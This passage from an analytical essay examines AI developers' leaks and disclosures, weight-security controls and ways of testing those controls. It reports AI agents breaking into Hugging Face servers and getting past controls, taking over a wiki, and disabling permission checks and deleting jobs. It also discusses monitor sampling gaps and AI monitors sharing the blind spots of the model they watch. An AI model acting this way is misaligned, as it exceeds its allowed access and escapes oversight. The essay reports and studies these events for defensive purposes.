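The two explanations are compatible, since both attribute the leak to a staff member's mistake, but they suggest different remedies. The official statement suggests only that the person should be more careful, while Cherny's posts point to a weakness in the process, which depended on somebody performing a step correctly each time. His explanation also fits Anthropic's claim that nobody had bypassed its release safeguards, because doing a step wrongly is different from deciding to skip it. But it means that staff did not follow the normal procedure exactly, and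 that nothing in the procedure caught the mistake.

Cherny's remark about firing also gives other engineers at Anthropic some reason to believe that they can admit a mistake and keep their jobs. Outsiders cannot check how the company otherwise treated the engineer, and being kind to staff in public makes a company look better, but it would have been easy to say nothing.

"Never an individual's fault" is too strong as a general rule, because it would excuse the Mythos contractor's worker even if that person had knowingly broken the terms of access. Cherny also held this principle before the event, so it cannot be a finding about this mistake. He was probably right that the engineer was not at fault, but readers have to take his word for it.

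A reader also cannot learn the following from either explanation:

- which step went wrong, whether anyone had written it down, and whether a second person was supposed to check it;
- what Anthropic changed after the exposure of February 2025, and why that did not prevent this one;
- how Anthropic learned of the leak, when it withdrew the package, and how many people had downloaded it by then;
- whether the archive reported in its cloud storage was really public, and for how long;
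- whether a safeguard or luck kept credentials out of the package.

The question about February 2025 matters most because the company has to explain why it still relied on a manual step after the first leak, and the engineer probably did not make that decision.

### What OpenAI published about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has shown that a developer can publish far more. It connected the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents on July 20, 2026, and published a notice disclosing this the next day. OpenAI (2026) then added dated updates to the notice, including one on July 29 about the outside experts it had brought in. It published the full technical report on August 26, 37 days after it made the connection. According to Fortune (2026), that report was 37 pages long, and an independent report published the same day was 91 pages.

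The technical report covers most of the checklist. It gives a dated sequence of events beginning on May 8, and describes the alert that led to the discovery and the controls that the agents got past. OpenAI also gives figures for the exposure, such as the 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code, and for its own response, such as the 22 administrator accounts it removed. It identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1", which protects that company while keeping the account complete. It divides its plan of action into security, monitoring, alignment (training models to do what their developers intend) and incident response.

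OpenAI's report on itself contained enough to embarrass the company, despite its obvious reason to be lenient. OpenAI conceded in the introduction that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline finding from the report.

The independent inquiry came from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms unusually clearly in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment for the work. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of its agents' actions, and in return it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had agreed in advance that they could describe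 the scope and terms of their work. They state at the top of the report that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

That last statement is worth copying because readers cannot see what was removed from a redacted report, but they can learn whether the people who saw everything thought it mattered. OpenAI still had some influence on the report, since the investigators also changed its emphasis and tone in places after hearing from the company.

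The narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Wijk and colleagues mostly examined the agents' behavior from July 7 to July 13. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned corrections, or the earlier incidents during training. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out or try to confirm its claims. As a result, only OpenAI has examined why a warning in May did not reach the people who needed it. In an accidental release, the failure lies in the organization, so an investigation with the same scope would leave out the main subject.

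METR has since said that investigators in a deeper inquiry should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder. METR also suggested that narrower inquiries could come first, to give the public the basic facts sooner. Investigators of a packaging mistake would probably need only the build logs, the download records and a few interviews, so the effort involved is a poor excuse for not inviting them.

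### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

The Hugging Face reports dealt with one exceptional event, and OpenAI adopted a regular disclosure procedure only after another embarrassment. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the episode did not fit neatly into the European code's reporting categories either.

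On September 16, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. Misalignment here means behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The procedure works as follows:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. Safety and alignment teams assess what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it.
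3. They assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. A larger investigation has no fixed deadline, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* noted.
4. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

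OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, though Fried and Sabin reported that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. It will also publish some cases before it has fully corrected the behavior. The deadlines are a large improvement on its earlier practice, when it published one of the first six reports about sixteen weeks after discovering the case.

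The procedure covers the conduct of models, so it would not apply to an engineer who publishes the wrong file, but a developer could easily extend it to accidental and unauthorized releases. The Claude Code leak became public on Tuesday, March 31, 2026. Under the extended procedure, counting from that date, Anthropic would have had to publish a report by April 8 if the case was ready for disclosure, or by April 16 if it needed a minor investigation. Either deadline would have allowed enough time to find out which step had gone wrong.

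The deadlines would have helped less in the more serious cases. OpenAI intends the slow track, which has no deadline, mainly for complex cases that involve third parties, and said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Miqu leaked through a customer and access to Mythos Preview leaked through a vendor, so both might have gone on the slow track too. A better rule would require a short first notice within six business days in every case and leave only the full report without a deadline. OpenAI issued a first notice about the Hugging Face incident in one day.

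The other weakness is that OpenAI decides everything. An employee can appeal to senior leadership, but the leaders may be the people who least want to publish. In the wiki case, company officials already had the information, but Reuters, not the company, made it public.

### How much a developer should publish

Trade secrecy is one legitimate reason for companies to say little. A detailed report on a release process can show competitors how a company builds its products and which vendors it uses. That justifies leaving out some details, but very few of the checklist items depend on them. Competitors already had the source code for Anthropic's version 2.1.88, and they would gain nothing from knowing what hour the company withdrew it or whether one person or two had approved it.

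Attackers read these reports too, so developers usually repair a fault before describing it publicly. If Anthropic had explained exactly how the forum's members found Mythos Preview while the same route was still open, others would have used it. OpenAI reported a flaw in its package server to the software's developer, JFrog, on July 6, worked with JFrog to check the patches, and described the flaws publicly in August. A developer that has lost the weights of a dangerous model has no fault to repair that would make the details safe to release, so it should never publish where the copies are.

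The legal risk of publishing is harder to address. Customers, shareholders or regulators can use a company's admissions against it, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from naming a customer whose employee leaked a model, so lawyers tend to prefer a short statement. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside counsel, an arrangement that can help an American company keep some findings confidential in a lawsuit. OpenAI published a long report anyway, and its alignment researcher Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that, besides the rapid progress of its models, there were things inside the company to improve. A smaller developer that can't take that risk might reasonably give the full findings to a regulator, if the law keeps them confidential, and publish only a summary.

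The first reason to publish is that other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it. OpenAI argued in its framework that examples could help them recognize problems they will meet as their own systems reach similar abilities. Other companies could learn a good deal from an honest report on Claude Code, even though every competent programmer already knows about source maps. Programmers at Anthropic had known about them since the first leak, and the report could explain why that knowledge did not lead to a working check.

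Publication also lets outsiders test what a company claims. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the developers "can examine for themselves". A company chooses what goes into its own report, and an outsider without access to its records can't tell what it left out. But precise claims are still easier to disprove than vague ones such as "human error", which nobody can contradict. Hugging Face could have used its own records of the break-in to contradict OpenAI's dates, and the thousands of people with copies of the Claude Code package could have contradicted a false description of its contents.

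The stronger objection is that voluntary reports come mostly from companies willing to write them. The Business Times reported that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. Candid companies may also look worse than silent ones, because readers tend to treat the number of reports as the number of incidents. OpenAI warned that its six reports did not show how often its models misbehave. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover such events, and that expanding the laws would be a more durable solution than relying on companies to report voluntarily.

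That seems right for lost weights and for access to dangerous models, where the public has a stake in the answer and the developer has the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Smaller leaks hardly need a statute or a 37-page report. Anthropic could have answered most of the open questions about the Claude Code leak in two pages.

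## Changing the controls and checking that they work

An investigation is only useful if the developer changes something afterwards, and outsiders can rarely see whether that happened. The best evidence is a developer's own statement that a leak led to a particular change. If a change follows a leak without such a statement, the developer may have already been planning it. A developer that announces no change may still have made one.

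### What changed after each leak

After LLaMA leaked, Meta stopped limiting its model weights to applicants it had vetted. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, whose weights people could download after accepting a license that allowed most commercial use, and it published the weights of Llama 3 and Llama 4 over the next two years. Whether the leak persuaded Meta that vetting was pointless is a guess, because Meta was already arguing for wider access when it announced LLaMA, and it stood to gain if programmers built on its models instead of OpenAI's. The change prevents unauthorized releases only in the sense that Meta now authorizes almost everybody to have the weights.

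Arthur Mensch announced no new precautions when he confirmed the Miqu leak. The watermark that The Decoder mentioned was already in the file when it leaked. Mistral's contracts with its business customers are private, so the company could have tightened their terms without anyone else noticing.

OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9, 2024, thirteen days after the artists' protest. The launch gave people much less reason to use a tester's shared token, but the protest probably didn't prompt it, because companies take longer than thirteen days to prepare such launches. OpenAI was also keeping its weights on its own servers before the protest. An earlier VentureBeat article about a 2023 study quoted what appears to be OpenAI's policy of giving outsiders its most capable models through an interface, so that weights and source code "remain controlled". It is harder to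 tell whether OpenAI now treats its testers differently. When it promised in September 2026 to let outside groups assess models during training, it published no terms of access.

Anthropic made the most explicit promise. After the Claude Code leak, its spokesperson said that the company was "rolling out measures to prevent this from happening again", according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026). Anthropic itself linked the measures to the leak, but it did not describe them, so outsiders cannot check them. After the website leak, Anthropic closed public access to its store of unpublished files. It did not say at the time whether it had also made new files private by default, which would do more to prevent another leak.

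### What Anthropic changed for its vendors

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, which assesses the dangers its models pose, has since described what is almost certainly the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, workers hired by outside vendors to label data got an API key, which works like a tester's token, through a weakness in a data-collection platform. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

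The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Anthropic learned of the access through an outside tip, and that the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors were using models outside their assigned work. They exploited a flaw to get the key, so their conduct was closer to a break-in than to a tester lending out his account.

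The same platforms had a much larger fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of the vendors' traffic, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated would-be weapon makers. Both faults ended in April, but it is unclear whether Anthropic found one while looking into the other.

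Closing the route was a direct response to the leak, but Anthropic's later rules for outside partners had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because somebody had misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic says partners must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These include hardened test environments with no internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The rules are for evaluators, so they would probably not have stopped a data labeler with a key he should never have had.

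In May 2025, well before the leak, Anthropic already had strict written requirements for third parties, including role-based access, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of model deployments. But the company later admitted, in a statement quoted by The Next Web, that its first Risk Report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Controls do little for a system that a developer has overlooked, so developers should begin any change of controls by listing every place where their models run and every group of people who can reach them.

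### More automation or more process

Boris Cherny argued that the remedy for the Claude Code leak was more automation, with Claude checking the results, rather than more process. Organizations usually react to an embarrassing mistake by adding process, such as sign-offs, checklists and meetings.

There is a good case for his view. The leak happened because somebody did a manual step wrongly, and another manual step would create another chance for error. Cherny also observed more generally that automating one stage of a job moves the bottleneck to the next (Fortune, 2026). Once Claude could write the code, reviewing it became the constraint, so Anthropic gave that work to a team of Claude instances. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, could not recall a single change in the previous four months that Claude had not helped to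 write. People cannot carefully read every change when Claude contributes to that much code.

Fung also tells her team to question old processes and drop those that no longer make sense. This is sensible, but it can lead a team to drop safety steps it still needs. If a team adds a sign-off because of a leak, few people will remember the reason after a year without another leak, and the sign-off will look like a waste of time. An automatic check takes almost no effort to keep, so people have little reason to remove it.

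It is less clear what changed at Anthropic. Fung does not connect her team's practices with the leak, and Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes in May 2025, ten months before the leak. That review was for code repositories containing weights and security systems, and may not have covered Claude Code's packaging. If any part of Cherny's remedy was new, it was probably having Claude check the finished release.

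The main objection is that an automated check may have the same blind spots as whatever it checks. Suppose Claude writes the packaging settings and a second instance of Claude, with a 5% miss rate, reviews them. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first instance's mistakes, 5 of every 100 mistakes get through. But both instances learned from the same data and may share a wrong belief, such as that a bundler leaves out source maps unless told to make them. If half of the mistakes come from shared beliefs, and the reviewer misses all of those and 5% of the rest, 52 or 53 of every 100 get through. These numbers are invented, but a second check can catch far fewer mistakes than its own error rate suggests when it shares the first instance's beliefs. Human colleagues have the same problem, though they usually differ more in background than two copies of a model do.

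Two of Anthropic's safeguards failed together when a setting meant for internal use switched off both its biology filters and the record of what they would have caught. The record could not reveal that the filters were off, because the same setting controlled both. No model was at fault, but a developer that relies on one model for both writing and reviewing creates a similar dependence.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed during those eleven months for misuse, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web mentions anyone reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude had not flagged. Without such a sample,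 staff would miss any type of misuse that Claude fails to recognize.

Some evidence also supports Cherny's side. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft Risk Report misrepresented what the company knew. In 24 minutes it produced three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not take the time to address the first two in detail. Claude can evidently find faults that experienced staff have let through, at least in their prose, but someone still has to act on them.

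Cherny seems right about the source map, but for a reason that has little to do with Claude. A rule that lists the contents of the finished package and stops the release if it finds a source map does not depend on anyone's judgment, so it works even if the person who wrote the settings overlooked the file. Claude is more useful for catching unexpected problems, such as a file that no rule forbids but that plainly doesn't belong in a release. Automation still requires a small amount of process, because people should decide who may change the rule or switch it off.

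Fung's team has Claude review routine code, while human experts review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system decides whom or what to trust. A one-line change to a packaging file could miss human review because it looks routine. A developer that divides reviews this way should therefore treat any setting that controls what leaves the company as security-sensitive.

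Mistakes by AI checkers will matter more as developers use them more widely. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". Such a system might notice an employee preparing a leak. But if the insider is an AI model, the AI searching the records may share its tendencies as well as its factual mistakes, and so may fail to flag its behavior.

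### Who can reach the weights

The strictest controls protect weights, because a developer cannot recall them once they are released. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, provides the usual standard for this protection. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should also stop organized criminals and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a more detailed specification for level 5, appeared in 2026.

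An accidental release involves no attacker, so these levels do not directly measure protection against it. A developer could keep foreign intelligence services out of its network and still upload the wrong folder. But many of the same controls help, because they also restrict what the developer's own staff can do.

The simplest change is to give fewer people access to the weights. In plans it first published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, and temporary permissions instead of permanent ones. If a thousand researchers can run experiments but only twenty can ever copy the weights, far fewer people could leak them.

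Anthropic's two-person approval works in four steps:

1. An employee who needs the weights proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason.
3. A second person approves the request at that moment.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights prevents an engineer from opening them by accident and a thief from getting them with one stolen account. It is less effective when someone has a good reason to ask for access, because the second person approves the purpose and may not see what the engineer does next, such as copying the file to a storage folder that turns out to be public. A developer should therefore require another approval when weights leave the secure environment, and the person giving it should see the destination.

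Both controls belong to the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic's set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before deciding whether the model needed it. The standard aims to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and what Anthropic calls "basic" insiders. It is not meant to stop "sophisticated" insiders or states that specifically target the company.

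Anthropic does not claim that its standard would stop sophisticated insiders, a category it defines by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. An ordinary researcher who can ask for the weights is therefore a sophisticated insider. The category includes nearly everyone in the company who could pass weights to a friend, as some LLaMA recipient probably did. Two-person approval is still an obstacle for these people. Until May 14, 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it in the same month that it put the standard into effect.

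Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to keeping protections at least as robust as these and describing changes to them in its Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's first 2026 version, lists this among the commitments Anthropic will keep regardless of what its competitors do. The policy mentions RAND's level 4 only as something the whole industry would probably need for more dangerous models, and Anthropic does not commit to reaching it alone.

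In the August Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls on weights, according to ai.rud.is. They include two-person approval, lists of software that may run on company machines, restrictions on where staff may store files in the cloud, and a requirement that people with special privileges log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six were affected. It is reasonable to hide weaknesses from attackers, but doing so also prevents outsiders from judging whether the controls work.

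ASL-3 was already in force when the Claude Code source and the Mythos drafts leaked, but neither contained model weights. RAND has since extended its security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, while a developer can keep weights in a few guarded places.

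### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the environments where it keeps model weights, a control it considers unusual. Its systems can block the traffic if more data than usual starts to leave. Because the weights are so large, a thief who had got past every other control would still need a long time to remove them, and might be caught in the meantime.

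A file of *S* bytes contains 8*S* bits, so at a rate of *R* bits per second it takes

*t* = 8*S* / *R* seconds

to leave. Anthropic has not published its limit. At 10 megabits per second, slower than most home connections, one terabyte takes 8 trillion / 10 million = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
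| The same model, quantized to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days |
| All four LLaMA models | 219 gigabytes | 2 days |
| The Claude Code source map | 59.8 megabytes | 48 seconds |
| An access token | Under 1 kilobyte | Under a thousandth of a second |

The limit slows the loss of weights but does practically nothing for code, and tightening it would not change that. If the developer needs a day to notice that something is wrong, it can allow up to 93 megabits per second and a terabyte will still take at least a day to leave. That speed leaves room for a good deal of ordinary work. To make the source map take a day, the developer would have to allow only about 5.5 kilobits per second, a tenth of the speed of an old dial-up modem. A source map also leaves inside a release that the company intends to send out, so the transfer would not look unusual.

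Even for weights, a nine-day delay is useful only if somebody is watching for a leak. The contractors' route to Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks before an outsider reported it. If a developer took three weeks to notice a steady leak of 10 megabits per second, it would lose more than two terabytes. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the environment, or a thief could get around it by splitting the file across twenty connections.

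A developer sometimes has to move weights quickly, for example to a cloud company that will run the model for customers. It cannot wait nine days each time, so it needs a faster, approved route, which is where an accident is most likely. If an engineer used that route to send weights to a public folder, the limit would not delay anyone who downloaded them from there. This is another reason to require a second approval at the exit.

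The most thorough solution would be to keep weights on a network with no outside connection. In May 2025, Anthropic called limits on outgoing data a step in that direction. A year later it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, though it was still studying the question. It says the limits have forced it to learn which data leave its systems and why. That knowledge may be the more immediate benefit, because a company needs to know its normal traffic to spot anything unusual.

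### Testing a control before it is needed

An organization can't know whether a control works without testing it. It is better to do this by causing small, harmless failures on purpose than by waiting for the next leak. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people took a lucky escape as a sign that all was well, so an organization could mistake a near miss for evidence that its controls work.

A developer can test a release gate by planting a forbidden file, such as a dummy source map, in a copy of the project and running the normal release procedure, but sending the package to a private registry. If the package arrives with the dummy inside, the gate does not work. The tester should then hide the dummy in other ways, such as under a different name or in a zip archive. Bundlers can also write a source map into the program file itself, where a rule that checks for map files would miss it. A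 simple rule gives the same result every time, so trying ten hiding places is more informative than trying one ten times. The developer should repeat the test whenever it changes its build tools.

A check that relies on judgment, whether Claude's or a person's, needs to be tested repeatedly. Suppose that a reviewer misses each planted file with probability 5%. The chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so a reviewer who catches all 59 probably has a miss rate below 5%. Testing with 59 planted files may take an afternoon, and the developer can learn this without waiting for real leaks. The developer should tell human reviewers that such tests happen and should not use the results to discipline them, because a reviewer who misses an obvious file most likely has too much to approve.

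Tests of token revocation need to be timed. A tester creates a token with no valuable permissions, has a machine outside the company send a request with it every second, and reports it to the on-call staff as leaked. The test ends when the requests start to fail, because a server may keep accepting the token for a while after someone says they have revoked it. One test should take place on a weekend night. Anthropic's 90 minutes in the Mythos case is a reasonable time to beat, but it excludes the time before Anthropic heard about the problem. To test detection as well, the tester should skip the report and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

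A mock leak tests the whole response. The security team could post a large file of random numbers on a public site under an invented name, label it as the weights of an unreleased model, and tell only two or three people about the test. The team would then watch whether anyone finds the file, who receives the news, how they grade it, and whether they can reach the person who is allowed to suspend access. They should not send a takedown notice, since a false one would be a misrepresentation. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed the related ideas of simulating attacks by insiders and placing fake weights inside its own systems that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. Honest staff have no reason to open the fakes, so there should be few false alarms.

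Outsiders often make better testers because they don't know where the company expects to find problems. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its own use of AI. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Testers should also check how much of the traffic a monitor examines. The cyber incidents that prompted the changes in Anthropic's Risk Report all occurred in a type of traffic where the company's monitor examined 0.2% of requests. If the monitor picks requests independently, the chance that it examines at least one of an agent's 100 requests is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18%. In another case, an agent working for an employee whose use of AI was not logged started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing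 jobs, and the activity was discovered only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm this.

### Counting repeats

Over a longer period, the simplest test of a control is whether the same fault recurs. For each leak, a developer can record the date, a one-sentence description of the mechanism, and the change meant to prevent a repeat. If a later leak happens through the same mechanism, the change failed.

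Source maps exposed Claude Code's source code in February 2025 and again in March 2026, so any controls added after the first leak did not prevent the second. Because of the repetition, Expert Insights asked whether Anthropic had adequate automatic checks for debugging files.

The test takes much longer to show that a repair has worked. If such leaks occur at random about once every thirteen months and nobody fixes anything, the chance of six months without one is e^(−6/13), or 63%. A developer that goes six months without leaking a source map would probably have done so without the repair. The chance falls to 5% only after about 39 months. The thirteen-month average is very rough because it comes from a single interval, but a better estimate is unlikely to make six months long enough. A developer can find a broken release check the same day by planting a file that the check should block.

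The result also depends on how broadly the developer describes the fault. Two cases fit the description "a source map in a Claude Code package". A broader description, "a private file that went public because nobody changed a default setting", also covers the Mythos drafts, and probably both source maps. By the broader description, Anthropic had the same accident twice in one week of March 2026, in two systems that presumably belonged to different teams. A developer that counts only the narrow kind will fix the packaging script and put off fixing the website.
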